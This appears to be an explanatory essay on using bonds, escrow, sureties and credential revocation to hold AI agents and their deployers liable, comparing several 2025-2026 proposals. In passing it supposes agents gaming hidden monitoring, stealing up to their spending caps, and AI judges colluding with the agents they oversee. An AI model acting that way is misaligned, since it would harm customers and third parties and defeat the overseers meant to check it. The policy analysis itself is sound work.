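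One proposal would require an agent to place a bond in escrow before accepting high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer verified that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, a smart contract would automatically send the bond to an insurance pool or the harmed party. The market could also revoke the agent's identity credentials, freeze its stake and flag its past transactions for investigation. Every agent, including any that another agent helped create, would have a cryptographic identity linked to a verified legal owner.

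This resembles Alston's scheme, except that a bond pays out only if an overseer finds malice or negligence. The overseer therefore has to judge how an agent behaved, much as a court does, and could excuse a careful agent that failed through bad luck. It might also find no fault in any of the 1,000 agents that sold shares in a falling market, and the bonds would then pay nothing for the diffuse harm that Alston most wants to cover.

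Tomašev and colleagues suggest two other tools for that kind of harm, neither of which requires a finding that anybody did wrong. The first is a charge on small harms as they occur. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95 per cent redundant would pay a high fee, because it made searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. The second is a circuit breaker that raises the cost of transactions, limits the fastest agents or pauses most activity when risk indicators pass a threshold.

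They also want to hide details of the monitoring from the agents, to make it harder to game. Alston wants defined triggers, which a deployer can read before risking its money. A compromise would be to publish the forbidden conduct and the penalty but keep the exact timing and methods of checks secret.

### Losses larger than any bond

A bond can do little to deter carelessness about a catastrophe. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so a precaution that halves the risk is worth up to $50,000 a year to society. But if the deployer can lose only a $1 million bond, the precaution is worth just $5 a year to the deployer. Money also can't adequately compensate for some harms. Pearson and her co-author give the example of an agent that publishes a client's psychiatric records, which can't be made private again.

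Pooling bonds helps with compensation up to a point. Ten thousand agents with a $5,000 bond each would provide $50 million, enough for many ordinary claims but only 0.5 per cent of a $10 billion loss. A shared fault could also produce claims against most of the agents in the same week. The risk is also hard to measure. Pearson and her co-author compare this difficulty to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that met their capital requirements turned out to have large exposures that the requirements had not counted.

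Limiting what an agent can do brings the possible loss closer to the size of the bond. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering every agent and capping the rate, value and volume of its transactions. If an agent can spend at most $10,000 a day and its deployer would notice a theft within two days, a $20,000 bond covers the money it can lose. But a spending cap doesn't limit the damage from dangerous information or an attack on a power station. For those risks, society has to rely on access controls and shutdowns, and a bond adds little at best.

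### Who can afford one

A compulsory bond favours deployers with cheap capital. *AgentCity* acknowledges that if stakes were large enough to deter theft, high-risk work would make sense only for institutions, staking pools and agents with idle money. Pearson and her co-author describe a capital requirement as a kind of tax that can drive activity elsewhere if it is too high.

Deployers may be able to provide security without locking up their own cash. Hua and colleagues compare agents with building contractors, who use performance bonds backed by an insurer or a surety, a firm that promises to pay if the contractor fails. The figures below assume a venue requires $60,000 of security for a year. The interest rates and the surety's premium are illustrative.

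| Source of the $60,000 | Yearly cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cash that could earn 5 per cent elsewhere | $3,000 | Only established firms have it |
| A loan at 25 per cent | $15,000 | It may exceed a small deployer's profit |
| A surety bond with a 3 per cent premium | $1,800 | A surety may refuse a deployer with no record |
| 10 per cent of $100,000 in monthly sales, kept for six months | No initial outlay | Only $10,000 is available after a month |

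A surety usually tries to recover what it pays from the contractor, so a contractor with assets still has a reason to be careful. A contractor without assets lacks that reason, so the surety may turn it away or ask for collateral. A venue could admit a newcomer without assets to small jobs and build up its bond from its earnings, provided the jobs were small enough that the newcomer could not steal much more than the bond held at the time.

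A bond requirement is meant to exclude some deployers. If a deployer can't pay for the harm its agent is likely to cause and no surety will back it, other people are bearing the cost of its business. But a surety may also reject a safe newcomer because it can't measure the risk.

### Penalties without a hearing

Automatic forfeiture is fairest when the rule leaves little to interpret. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) gives the example of a provider who promises that an email assistant will write only to people on a specified list, and deposits a reserve to back the promise. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise posts a bond and makes a claim, and a verifier checks the agent's recorded actions to see whether it emailed anyone who wasn't on the list.

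It isn't simple to tell whether an agent was negligent or made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Alston accepts that some decisions will need human discretion. A venue can freeze a cash bond while it decides, and it can reserve hearings for larger penalties. If 5 per cent of triggers are false and a $200 hearing always corrects them, hearings prevent more wrongful loss than they cost, on average, when the penalty exceeds $4,000.

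Cancelling an agent's credential can hurt its deployer more than taking the bond. If an agent earns its deployer $3,000 a month, a mistaken two-month ban costs the deployer $6,000, which is more than a $5,000 bond. A venue could suspend only the agent's riskier permissions until someone had reviewed the case. A pseudonymous deployer could contest the penalty by submitting logs signed with the agent's key, but might have to reveal its identity to explain how carefully it had tested the agent.

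There may be too many cases for people to hear. Pearson and her co-author expect AI systems to do much of the judging, but they think it is circular to trust AI judges to police AI agents that nobody trusts. A judge capable enough to understand advanced agents might collude with them, while a weaker one might miss what they were doing. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply the AI judges, test them strictly and protect them from manipulation. That would reduce the risk of bias towards one party, though judges built on the same model could still share its mistakes.

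### Agents that go elsewhere

An agent can avoid a bond by moving to a venue that doesn't require one. Suppose an honest agent sells $100,000 of services a month at a 10 per cent margin, and its $60,000 bond costs $600 a month. It gains by moving only if it loses less than 6 per cent of its sales. A cheat with the same sales and margin, but a 5 per cent monthly chance of forfeiting the bond, has an expected cost of $3,600 a month ($600 plus 5 per cent of $60,000), so it would move even if it lost a third of its sales. Venues without bonds would therefore attract the worse agents, and customers who noticed would have a reason to avoid those venues.

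But this reply works only for harm to customers. Someone who hires an agent to trade shares may not care whether its sales hurt other investors, and will prefer the cheaper venue. Alston's proposal is mainly about harm spread across many people, and for that kind of harm someone other than the customer has to require the bond.

Pearson and her co-author suggest that providers of computing power, which agents need, should refuse agents without credentials. They cite a proposal by Shruti Rajagopalan, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, to treat such an agent like a ship without a nationality, which maritime law presumes to be acting unlawfully. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a system in which other agents would refuse to serve a sanctioned agent or risk sanctions themselves. It also considers whether a sanctioned agent's operator could create a "new" agent.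 A blockchain could record which agent or operator created each agent, making it harder for a newcomer to hide its origins.

These proposals don't reach an agent that runs on its owner's hardware, uses a stolen credential or finds a provider that doesn't comply. Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* concludes that capital requirements can work on agents that depend on lawful infrastructure but mostly not on fully independent ones. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) expects that, without a change of course, a vast agent economy will emerge by accident and will probably be open to the human economy. Agents would then have many places to trade, so a venue that excluded an agent couldn't stop it from trading elsewhere.

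Countries could compete for agents in the same way. In the summer of 2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own, run and bear responsibility for corporations. Several American states have considered bills that would bar AI from legal personhood. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that federal AI legislation is moving slowly and that victims' main recourse in the near term is to sue under existing laws. If Argentina registered agent-owned companies with little capital and other countries' venues accepted them, an agent could avoid a strict bond at home by incorporating in Argentina. To prevent this, a venue would have to require its own deposit wherever the company was registered.
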